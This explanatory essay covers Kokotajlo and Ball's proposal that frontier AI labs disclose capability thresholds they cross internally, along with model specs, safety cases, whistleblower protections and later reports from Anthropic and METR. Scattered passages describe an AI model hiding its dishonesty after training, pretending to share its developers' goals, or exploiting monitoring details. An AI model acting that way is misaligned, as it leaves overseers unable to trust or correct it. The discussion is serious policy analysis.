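# Kokotajlo and Ball's Proposal That AI Labs Disclose Capability Thresholds Crossed Internally

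## What did Kokotajlo and Ball propose, and why did they propose it together?

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed that the public should learn when a leading AI company first observes a major new capability in one of its models, even if the company has not released it. They argued for this and three related measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024): published documents on how companies want their models to behave, published arguments that the models are safe, and legal protection for employees who report violations or serious risks.

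Frontier labs are the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Kokotajlo named OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. Most frontier labs publish a safety plan that states which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The plan usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab must have stronger safeguards in place. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A model can cross a threshold well before any customer sees it, because the lab tests models during development and may first use them for its own research and coding, which is called internal deployment.

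### The bill that divided them

The op-ed grew out of a fight over a California bill, SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care against "critical harm", write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct by a model, or comparably grave harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers who did not comply.

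Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any rules had to be based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The companies held much of that evidence, and Ball and Kokotajlo's argument starts roughly from this point.

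Kokotajlo and Ball had been on opposite sides of the debate over SB 1047, a California AI bill. Kokotajlo spent about two years on OpenAI's policy research team, mostly forecasting, and left in April 2024. That November, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he explained that he had lost hope that the company would responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter and more capable than people. He refused to sign exit papers that contained a non-disparagement clause, even though this put his vested equity at risk. After the press reported on it, OpenAI changed its policy, and he kept the equity. In August 2024, he and another former employee, William Saunders, urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they pointed out that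 labs had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments. The bill would have forced labs to show the public that they were keeping those commitments.

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had opposed the bill almost from the start. An early draft required developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". In an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2024 as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, Ball objected that nobody can easily guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't be used for bad purposes. In *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he also objected that the bill would outlaw future near-frontier open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download.

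Legislators softened SB 1047 over the summer, but Ball still opposed it. Days after the veto, in a discussion that Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) published as *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, he argued that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a technology changing this quickly, or when a model had "materially enabled" a harm. He thought publishing safety plans was a good idea in general, and that the whistleblower protections and perhaps the audits might be worth passing separately. He also thought people disagreed about the bill because they disagreed about what AI would soon be able to do, and that the staff of four companies knew far more about that than anyone else.

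### The argument for transparency

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in TIME that they still disagreed about SB 1047, but they shared an uncertainty about how AI would develop. Forecasters' expectations for the next decade ranged from something like the arrival of word processing, through something like the smartphone or the internet, to AGI. Because developers train neural networks instead of programming them, the results may surprise even the developers.

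They added that the knowledge that could narrow this range is unevenly spread. The most advanced research increasingly happens inside the largest AI companies, which now rarely publish it. Yet these companies say that society should set AI policy by democratic deliberation. The public and most experts cannot deliberate about systems they do not know exist. One likely result is bad law, because a misinformed public may support harmful rules. Another is that lawmakers fail to pass a law when one is needed.

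The last step of their argument is about power. A company could build a system of world-changing ability more or less in secret, and only the company and a few senior officials might then know about it. Ball and Kokotajlo thought this was uncomfortably close to the situation at the time, and incompatible with republican government.

These reasons do not depend on each other, which helps explain how Kokotajlo and Ball could make the proposal together. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as word processing has little cause to fear a secret concentration of power, but can still want legislators to know what they are regulating. The fear about power rests on the stronger assumption that AI may become capable enough for secret possession of it to be dangerous. Kokotajlo plainly believed this, and Ball took it seriously. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo traced the problem to the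 economics of AI: a company spends billions of dollars on one training run to produce an artificial mind that it can copy cheaply, and whoever controls the data center controls all the copies. Ball said he had begun writing about AI out of a similar worry that a spy agency and a few firms would have superintelligence and ordinary people would not.

Kokotajlo and Ball argued for transparency because they thought it had less downside than other regulation and would draw wider support. In their view, a government could impose each of the four measures or companies could adopt it voluntarily, and each would do some good alone.

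### Telling the public that a lab has reached a capability

The op-ed spends one paragraph on its first measure, called threshold disclosure here. When a frontier lab "first observes" that it has reached a "novel and major capability (as measured by the lab's own safety plan)", it would have to disclose that fact but not its methods. The lab could stay anonymous if it made the announcement through the US AI Safety Institute, which was then the federal government's body for studying AI risks.

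A lab's duty to disclose would therefore begin when it observes a capability, whether or not it releases the model. SB 1047 had no equivalent. The version the California Legislature passed would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to file a compliance statement within 30 days of first using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation. The second requirement would have covered internal deployment, but both reports would have gone to the Attorney General, and discovering a capability would not have triggered either one.

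The word "thresholds" comes from Ball's summary on The Cognitive Revolution, not from the op-ed. He spoke there of informing the public and the government about "capabilities thresholds". His example was Anthropic, whose safety plan has numbered AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic's models were at level 2 and the company became convinced that one had reached level 3 for the first time, there would be some mechanism for informing the public. Ball also said that a lab would have to publish a safety plan, a condition the op-ed only implies. Most labs had published one by then, though not all.

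The condition matters because, without a published plan, nobody outside a lab could tell what it had announced or notice that it had announced nothing. The plan also narrows the measure, because a safety plan lists dangers, while Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to see beneficial capabilities coming as well as harmful ones. A lab that measured novelty by its plan might never have to mention a breakthrough in medicine, for example. The op-ed sets no deadline and does not specify who checks the lab's judgment, which are two of the practical difficulties of making such a rule work.

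### Model specs

A model spec states how a developer wants its model to behave and which principles take priority when they conflict. By the time of the op-ed, OpenAI had published one for ChatGPT, and Anthropic had published the "constitution" it uses in training and the system prompts, or standing instructions, for its Claude models. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards to make publishing such documents the norm.

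In TIME, they gave three reasons for developers to publish their specs. With a published spec, users can tell intended behavior from unintended, and researchers can collect and study the unintended cases. Publication also makes it more likely that someone will spot a flaw in the spec and that the developer will fix it quickly, much as open-source code can become more secure when many people read it. Their most important reason was democratic. They argued that as AI systems spread through the economy and government, people have a right to know what goals and principles developers are training those systems to follow.

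Kokotajlo explained this last reason on the podcast. OpenAI's spec ranks the company's instructions above those of the business building an app, and the business's instructions above the user's. No law or industry norm required companies to reveal the higher-ranking instructions, and some models had instructions to conceal them. He gave the example of Google's Gemini, which had put racially diverse people into pictures whether or not the user wanted them. He attributed this to its system prompt. That episode was mostly comic, but he found the same arrangement terrifying once everyone relies on AGI for advice and only a few people at one company know whose agenda it serves.

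The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that a company could get around the rule by dropping its constitution, training its model simply to maximize users' ratings, and presenting this as letting people vote. Ball doubted that publication would push companies to do this, because getting a model to behave as intended is part of making a good product. Kokotajlo mostly agreed for the present, but he expected the two aims to conflict near AGI. For example, a lab might be able to read its model's reasoning reliably, and so keep control of it, only by using three times the computing power for the same performance. He thought labs would face several such choices.

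### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular AI system will not cause serious harm. In the op-ed, it builds on the model spec. The lab would explain how its model will pursue the intended goals and obey the intended principles, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. The cases would cover internal models, so companies could redact sensitive material. Outside scientists and the public would read and criticize the cases, which would not need a regulator's approval.

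Ball and Kokotajlo had rather different documents in mind. Ball's safety plan governs a company's work in general, and his safety case explains why a specific model is consistent with that plan and the company's other published commitments. Kokotajlo wanted a lab to explain why a system will not cause the bad things other people worry about. A paragraph would be enough for GPT-4, which was too limited to take over anything. The case for a system that could pretend to share its developers' goals should run to many pages, with experiments and reasons to trust them.

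Under Ball's version, a lab with an undemanding plan could write a flawless safety case. Kokotajlo's version avoids this problem because outsiders choose the concerns, but it works only if they can make the lab answer. He expected public pressure to force a response. People would raise a concern, the company's press office would ask the technical staff for a reply, and standards would rise as models improved. He said he had argued over such questions with colleagues in the cafeteria at OpenAI. Some took the risk of a deceptive model seriously and others dismissed it, and he wanted academics to hear those arguments and test them.

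Both men drew angry replies on Twitter for how they used the term "safety case". Kokotajlo's critics accused him of "safety washing" because he was applying the term to something fairly lax. By his account, they objected that a safety case in other industries has to meet strict rules and may need a quantitative estimate of risk. He conceded that he was asking for something less rigorous. The critics have a point about the term, which suggests more assurance than a paragraph with no required content can give. But the measure still works as a disclosure rule, because outsiders can criticize even a thin argument once it is public.

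### Whistleblowers in place of auditors

Ball called whistleblower protections the one essential measure of the four, because the scheme depends on them for enforcement. It relies on employees, rather than government audits or investigations, to reveal whether a lab follows its own safety plan. An employee who saw the lab depart from the plan would report it to the government and substantiate the claim, and officials would decide how to respond. To show why someone must check, Kokotajlo cited the release of GPT-4 in India, which he and Saunders had described in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* as a direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Nobody was hurt, but the company did not disclose it. Ball would let a lab depart from its plan if events made the plan outdated, provided the lab updated it or explained the departure.

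Labenz asked what would stop a company from getting rid of likely whistleblowers in advance. Ball called this a harder problem. He said that perhaps 250 people really matter at these companies, and he was betting that many of them have high integrity, are indispensable to their employers, and would speak up if they had to. Kokotajlo backed the protections but thought it entirely possible that companies would push such people out or keep them away from important decisions. Employees also can't report capabilities they don't know about. Labenz had heard that staff were learning of research projects later and later, and Ball agreed that the labs were dividing up information more tightly, partly for security.

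Kokotajlo also wanted an anonymous hotline to a government body with technical expertise, such as the AI Safety Institute. Employees could use it to raise concerns about decisions that broke none of their lab's promises. In his example, a lab finds that a model it relies on for most of its research is sometimes dishonest, and trains it on the detected cases until no more turn up. The training may have removed the dishonesty or taught the model to hide it. An employee who suspected the model was hiding it could ask outside experts whether the risk was acceptable. Kokotajlo and Ball both wanted reports to go privately to the government, since an employee often cannot prove a claim without revealing trade secrets.

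For the legal text, Kokotajlo and Ball pointed to SB 1047, and they judged its final whistleblower clause "reasonably close to the ideal". Existing law mainly covered people who reported violations of state law (The Markup, 2024). The bill went further, and legislators expanded its protections on the recommendation of an Assembly committee in June 2024. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opens with a quotation from an open letter that Kokotajlo had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies.

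The clause is stronger on retaliation than what the two men said on the podcast. Ball spoke of protection from lawsuits after the event. Kokotajlo recalled how much it had mattered to him to be legally in the clear, and said of whistleblowers that "they can still be fired" but that this didn't matter. But the California Legislature had barred developers from preventing employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. Firing someone is the most obvious form of retaliation. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its duties under the bill, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek an injunction. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates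 to the person who used it.

Neither man withdrew the op-ed's recommendation, so the podcast remarks are probably best read as the minimum that would let a scrupulous person come forward. The difference between the remarks and the recommendation still matters for Ball's wager. A few of those 250 people would accept losing their jobs, as Kokotajlo had been ready to lose his equity, but a scheme with no auditors can't rely on those few alone.

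### Where the authors part

Ball thought the labs should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. He thought rules written in advance would probably be bad, whereas better information would improve everyone's incentives, and legislators could later turn the practices that worked into law. He found the labs fairly responsible, but did not think his hunch about OpenAI's culture should decide policy. When Labenz asked why outsiders should not inspect the training process, Ball did not reject the idea, but he wanted private institutions to do it. He expected government to police models' manners and miss the serious risks. He compared the private institutions to marine insurance, which merchants developed over centuries to manage risks that no one had planned for. His early example was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

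Kokotajlo answered the same question with an unqualified yes. He wanted regulation to move decisions about frontier AI from the companies to government and the public, because he thought people racing to beat their competitors would convince themselves to take too much risk. He argued that learning from failure works for today's models, but that a single mistake near AGI could be irreparable. He wanted transparency first because it would lay the groundwork for "more competent weighty regulations" later. He shared some of Ball's low opinion of government, and said he favored it only because he saw no better option and would welcome one.

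## How would threshold disclosure work, and what could go wrong?

Under threshold disclosure, a lab defines a capability threshold in its safety plan and tests its models during development. When it concludes that a model has reached the threshold, it tells either the public or a government institute, which then informs the public and may withhold the lab's name. Most of the difficulty is in testing the models and interpreting the results.

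### From test result to public notice

Safety plans mostly describe thresholds in words, and no single test measures an ability such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Lab staff combine exam-style questions, long practical tasks that the model attempts alone, and trials in which people try a harmless but related task with and without the model's help. They may repeat the tests on several versions of the model saved during training. Someone then has to judge whether the results show that the model has the ability described in the plan.

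This makes it hard to say when a lab "first observes" a capability. It could be the day an engineer sees a surprising score, the day the testing team reports it, or the day senior staff accept the report, and these may be weeks apart. The op-ed also sets no deadline or standard of proof. A lab might have to disclose a crossing when it is certain, when it thinks one is likely, or as soon as it cannot rule one out. On the podcast, Ball gave the example of a company that had become convinced, which is a demanding standard.

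Ball and Kokotajlo also didn't specify what the notice should say beyond the fact that a lab had attained the capability, so one sentence might be enough. They named no penalty for failing to disclose, and a voluntary version could hardly carry one beyond embarrassment. The main risk for a lab that kept quiet would be that its own employees might reveal the capability.

Kokotajlo and Ball suggested reporting through the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The center has handled confidential material from labs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Government testers found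 ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Publishing notices without naming the lab would be a different job, especially if CAISI had to check each claim first.

### An example with dates

Suppose a lab concludes on day 0 that a model in training can carry out a serious cyberattack largely by itself, an ability its safety plan lists as a threshold. The lab sends out its threshold notice the same day. On day 20 it gives the model to its own researchers and engineers. On day 120 it releases the model with a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that labs usually publish at release.

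| Day | Event | What outsiders know under threshold disclosure | What outsiders know with only a system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab concludes that the model has reached the threshold | Some lab has a model with this ability | Nothing |
| 20 | Internal deployment begins | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 120 | Public release | The system card adds test results and safeguards | The ability, test results and safeguards, all at once |

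Outsiders gain 120 days, in which companies could repair vulnerable software and legislators could ask questions. How much of that time they keep depends on the reporting deadline, which the proposal doesn't set. If the lab had 30 days to report, the notice might come ten days after its staff began using the model. The start of internal deployment doesn't trigger a disclosure, although that may be when the model first gets access to the lab's own code and computers. The op-ed's safety cases, which would cover internal models, would have to fill that gap.

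If the lab decides never to release the model, outsiders would learn nothing about it from system cards, but they would still get the threshold notice on day 0.

### Two disclosures by Anthropic

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included tighter security against theft of the model and stronger defenses against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model crosses the corresponding threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make such weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It did conclude that the model was below the next level's threshold for autonomy, and METR later received the internal evidence for that conclusion.

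Taken literally, the op-ed's wording would have required no notice in this case, because Anthropic had not observed that the model had reached the threshold. But the public would want to know early that a leading lab could not rule out such a capability, and it learned this on release day. A better trigger would be the point at which a lab can no longer rule the capability out. This would cause some false alarms, but a lab would have to test to show that it owes no notice, whereas a lab that must report only confirmed crossings can avoid the duty by not testing.

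Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview come closer to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. Charnock and colleagues recount that by April 2026, before releasing the model generally, Anthropic had published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities. It also revealed that staff had used the model widely "during the later stages of its development" and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. The company said it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal deployment.

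This disclosure covered far more than the existence of a capability. It also probably came later than the proposal would have required, since Anthropic's staff were using the model widely before the company described it to outsiders. A leap in hacking ability would have required a notice only if Anthropic's safety plan contained a threshold for it. In both cases the company chose what to disclose and when.

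### How far internal models run ahead

Early notice is more useful the longer a lab keeps a strong model to itself. For example, on September 23, 2026, METR (2026) recorded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though probably unable to fully automate AI research. The public could read those observations 47 days later, on November 9, when METR posted the summary it had agreed for the model's system card.

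By then Anthropic had a stronger model. The Chinese news account 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives scores on AECI, an internal Anthropic index that combines results on many benchmarks into one number. An unreleased "Model 4", which finished training in September or October, scored 178.6, while the public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. A point on this index has no everyday meaning, but Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1. The figures come from the appendix to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published four days before the Mythos 5.2 summary, so the gap may have narrowed since.

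More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But some of the evidence is public, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

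Mills also found staff debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. Holding back a dangerous model may well be the right decision, but it also delays the system card, perhaps forever. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view had expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only four had expected public deployment.

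### Labs judge themselves

A lab that writes its own threshold can write it vaguely or raise it when a model comes close. A published plan gives some protection because outsiders can compare versions. A rule could also require labs to judge each model by the plan in force when its training began. Neither safeguard helps much if a lab interprets borderline evidence as showing that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

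Anthropic's reports on automated research show how hard the judgment can be. In February 2026, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. On most of its autonomy tests, models scored too near the top for the results to reveal much. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

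The company's August report exposed a narrower problem, which is that the public version sounded more certain than the private one. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

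Anthropic could defend its public sentence, and a lab in that position would probably not feel bound to issue a notice. Whistleblower protections would not help much either, because nobody had clearly broken a promise. An outside reviewer who could see the private evidence did help, but getting such a reviewer in is difficult. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the problem as circular because regulators cannot tell on their own what internal systems exist or what they can do, and only oversight could compel the information they need to oversee those systems.

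### Tests can miss a capability or come too late

An honest lab may still miss a capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were getting harder to measure. A less honest lab can postpone a test that might show it has crossed a threshold, and under the op-ed's wording it doesn't have to disclose anything until it has run the test.

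The best reply is to add a regular deadline to the trigger. Charnock and colleagues would have labs report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If the lab in the invented example had published its last report on day 0 and then refused to concede that anything had triggered a new one, it would still have to describe its internal models by day 90, a month before release.

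Charnock and colleagues accept that both halves of their rule have flaws. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while a report after each significant change is more informative but relies on labs to monitor themselves. Significant changes may also be frequent enough to tempt labs into rushed or improper reports. They mention that a significant change could be defined as anything that invalidates the lab's published safety case. This definition would link the first of Ball and Kokotajlo's measures to the third.

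### Anonymity, rivals and thieves

Ball and Kokotajlo named only four frontier labs, so a random guess at which lab sent an anonymous notice would be right a quarter of the time. The wording could also reveal the lab, because labs use different names and definitions for their thresholds. A notice that mentioned "ASL-4", for example, would identify Anthropic. An institute could translate each notice into common categories, but then outsiders could not check it against the lab's published plan. The proposal made anonymity optional, and labs that want to be held to their plans would do better to identify themselves.

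Even an anonymous notice might spur competitors. Knowing that something is possible helps a rival decide where to spend money, and a rival that believes it has fallen behind may take more risks to catch up. Charnock and colleagues worry, for example, that if a lab revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal use, others might speed up their own automated research.

Labs take seriously the concern that disclosure could help rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its October assessment, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed roughly this division, with the finding public and the method secret, and the example suggests that a company can accept it. It does not prove that the conclusions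 had no effect on rivals.

The worry about theft is mostly about timing. A public notice on day 0 would alert thieves to a valuable model, possibly before the lab has finished strengthening its security. A lab could notify the government at once and the public a few weeks later, when the safeguards are in place. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for information about how an internal model relates to public ones, with regulators and auditors getting it first and the public after a short delay. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a lab could use unfinished security work as a reason never to publish.

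### What a fuller notice would contain

People might learn very little from even a timely, accurate notice. Someone who reads that a lab has reached its cyberattack threshold would not learn whether staff are using the model, who monitors it, or what it can access. The notice could help an expert ask better questions, but a legislator would not know whether to act.

Charnock and colleagues describe what else a lab could disclose about models that do "privileged tasks", which include AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. A model counts even if customers can use it too. The disclosures cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For example, a lab would report how its internal models score on public benchmarks, how long they work without human direction, whether the lab has tried to fool its own monitoring systems,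 and roughly how many employees have access to the models.

Since the full list is long, they pick out four questions that they think bring large benefits at little cost or risk:

- What worrying behavior does the lab monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in the relevant areas?
- What safety measures apply to internal models?
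- What share of changes to the system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The question about differing capabilities is the closest to threshold disclosure, and it improves on it by requiring a lab to describe a large jump even if its safety plan had no threshold for it. In the invented example, answers to the other three questions would show outsiders what changed on day 20.

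Charnock and colleagues would give the public a high-level report, redacted where necessary, and share the sensitive parts confidentially with regulators and trusted evaluators. Those parts would include details such as how monitoring systems work, which a thief or a misaligned model could exploit. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues had already proposed reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. For Ball and Kokotajlo's purposes, the public report would still need to include important information, because sending all of it only to a regulator would do little to address their worry about secret power.

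Making a report longer also doesn't make it more truthful. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a lab's claims about models they cannot access. They think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can later be used as evidence against them. That seems optimistic after Anthropic's August report, where the difference between the public and private versions was revealed because METR had access to both.

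Four labs have shown that closer checking is possible. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company is releasing a model. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgments, including which redactions to contest.

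Threshold disclosure has a similar weakness: outsiders can't distinguish a lab that has found nothing from one that is hiding something, because both stay silent. If labs had to report every 90 days, outsiders would at least notice a missing report.

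## How was the proposal received, and what has been proposed since?

The op-ed drew little public reaction. A newsletter praised it, a well-known investor responded to that praise by attacking the AI safety movement, and a podcast hosted Kokotajlo and Ball for two hours. Supporters of the proposal quickly objected that outsiders also need some way to check what a lab discloses, and most later proposals try to provide one.

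### Praise, with conditions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, covered the op-ed the same month in *AI #86*. He thought people who disagreed about what to require of labs should still agree on the need to know what is going on, and he called the four measures "the least you can do". He wanted to add a way to verify that labs were giving complete answers, and a way to intervene if they disclosed something unacceptable or broke their promises. He thought the government should still have any information that was too dangerous to publish.

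Ball and Kokotajlo could write the op-ed together partly because they left open what the government should do with the information, so a power to intervene would have been hard to include.

In the same issue, Mowshowitz doubted a claim that labs were keeping much stronger models to themselves, or that any lab was holding back a worthy successor to GPT-4 for longer than a short period of final training and safety work. If he was right, a threshold notice would have arrived only shortly before the system card. Early notice looks more valuable now that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to release their best models at all.

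The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared Mowshowitz's post about the op-ed and replied that most of the AI safety movement wants to centralize AI in a few "opaque, black box, oligopolistic, unaccountable big companies". But the op-ed calls for those companies to be less opaque and easier to hold to account, and it would not license developers or limit who may train a model. Mowshowitz pointed out that the companies could adopt the measures voluntarily, and that Ball had spent the previous year fighting SB 1047. Andreessen's complaint applies better to rules with high fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than new ones. Long safety cases might impose such costs, but a company could write a threshold notice in an afternoon.

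When Nathan Labenz introduced Kokotajlo and Ball on The Cognitive Revolution, he said he found their recommendations very compelling and hoped to see them enacted. But he doubted that companies would consistently follow the rules in good faith, and he wanted the law to require third-party testing. Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should inspect the training process, while Ball preferred whistleblowers and private inspectors.

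### The idea returns in 2025

By the following year, even the system card seemed less dependable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* (2025) cited these events as reasons to demand more transparency, and quoted Ball and Kokotajlo on why public deliberation depends on it.

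Transformer also said companies should disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them, which is very close to threshold disclosure. It quoted Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rather than the op-ed. Wildeford wanted disclosure "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed" so that the public would have longer to prepare. Nothing in the essay shows that he took the idea from Ball and Kokotajlo, and his reason is more practical than theirs. In the essay's example, a lab learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, which biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately, whether or not anyone is debating a law.

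In an unsigned reply published with the essay, the writer complained that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra and wanted workable mechanisms. The writer asked how labs could share test results safely, what kind of audit works under a confidentiality agreement, and whether governments could require disclosure without driving models underground.

The complaint about the op-ed is fair. Later writers have proposed some of the missing mechanisms, including Charnock and colleagues' 90-day reports. The op-ed already partly addresses the last question, since keeping a model internal would not exempt a lab from disclosing that it had crossed a threshold.

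### Kokotajlo: publish the research itself

In his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argued that secrecy makes developers more likely to lose control of AGI, because few experts can check their work, and makes it easier for a small group to gain too much power.

AI 2040, a plan published in 2026 by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, goes much further than the op-ed. In its main scenario, the United States and China agree to limit the pace of AI development, and each must be able to verify that the other is complying. The plan's preferred arrangement is "total research transparency", in which nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs, would become public almost immediately. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would stay secret, along with much of the training data.

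Labs would do this research in data centers separate from those that serve customers. Each center would keep two databases. One would hold the weights and other secrets, and nobody could read it directly. The other would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and all data leaving the center would go into a public record. To prevent theft of the weights, the center would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auction the bandwidth. Members of the public could also buy computing time there to run their own experiments on partly trained models.

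AI 2040 proposes publishing the methods that the op-ed let labs keep secret, mainly to improve decisions. Officials who want expert advice on the latest systems now have to ask employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. If safety cases and their evidence were published without the redactions that the op-ed allowed, rival companies, academics and anyone else could check them for mistakes. AI 2040 also predicts that openness would make power harder to abuse and weaken the race between labs, since a lab gains little from a discovery that its competitors can read the same day.

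The main drawback is that secret projects could also read the published research. The plan's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, compared with 47 percent if outsiders received only redacted reports from auditors and 14 percent if researchers could not leave the secure site. The plan accepts the 67 percent figure because, in its view, bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects.

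That choice depends heavily on the treaty, under which the two governments would also limit new algorithms, leaving fewer secrets to steal. Without a treaty, a lab that published its methods would be giving them to every competitor, so the op-ed's compromise still makes sense. AI 2040 therefore doesn't show that Kokotajlo has given up on threshold disclosure for present conditions.

### Ball: check what the labs disclose

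Ball first addressed whom to regulate. In a mid-2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI rules should apply to certain companies, identified by features such as their spending on AI research, rather than to particular models, as SB 1047 had done. A company-wide duty suits internal deployment better because it can cover how a lab uses all its models, even before it releases them.

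By the time the paper appeared, Ball was working at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He later returned to think-tank work, and in February 2026 he discussed automated AI research in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He still thought that officials could not design good safety standards and that trusting the labs was the best available option. But he now argued that disclosure alone does little to create trust, and compared it to a law requiring Walmart to report its income in a world without auditors.

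Ball wanted private expert organizations to check whether labs live up to their public claims about safety and report what they find. These organizations could also advise the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. Congress might not have to act, because an insurer could refuse to cover a lab that failed the checks. In 2024 he had counted mainly on whistleblowers, but now he listed independent verification among his top priorities for the year. This brought him closer to Mowshowitz and Labenz on the need for checking, though he still didn't want the government to do it.

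He acknowledged that the inspectors could be too expensive for new companies, fall under the industry's influence or merely check boxes. He also disclosed that he advised a verification institute without pay and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup, so he had some interest in the idea's success.

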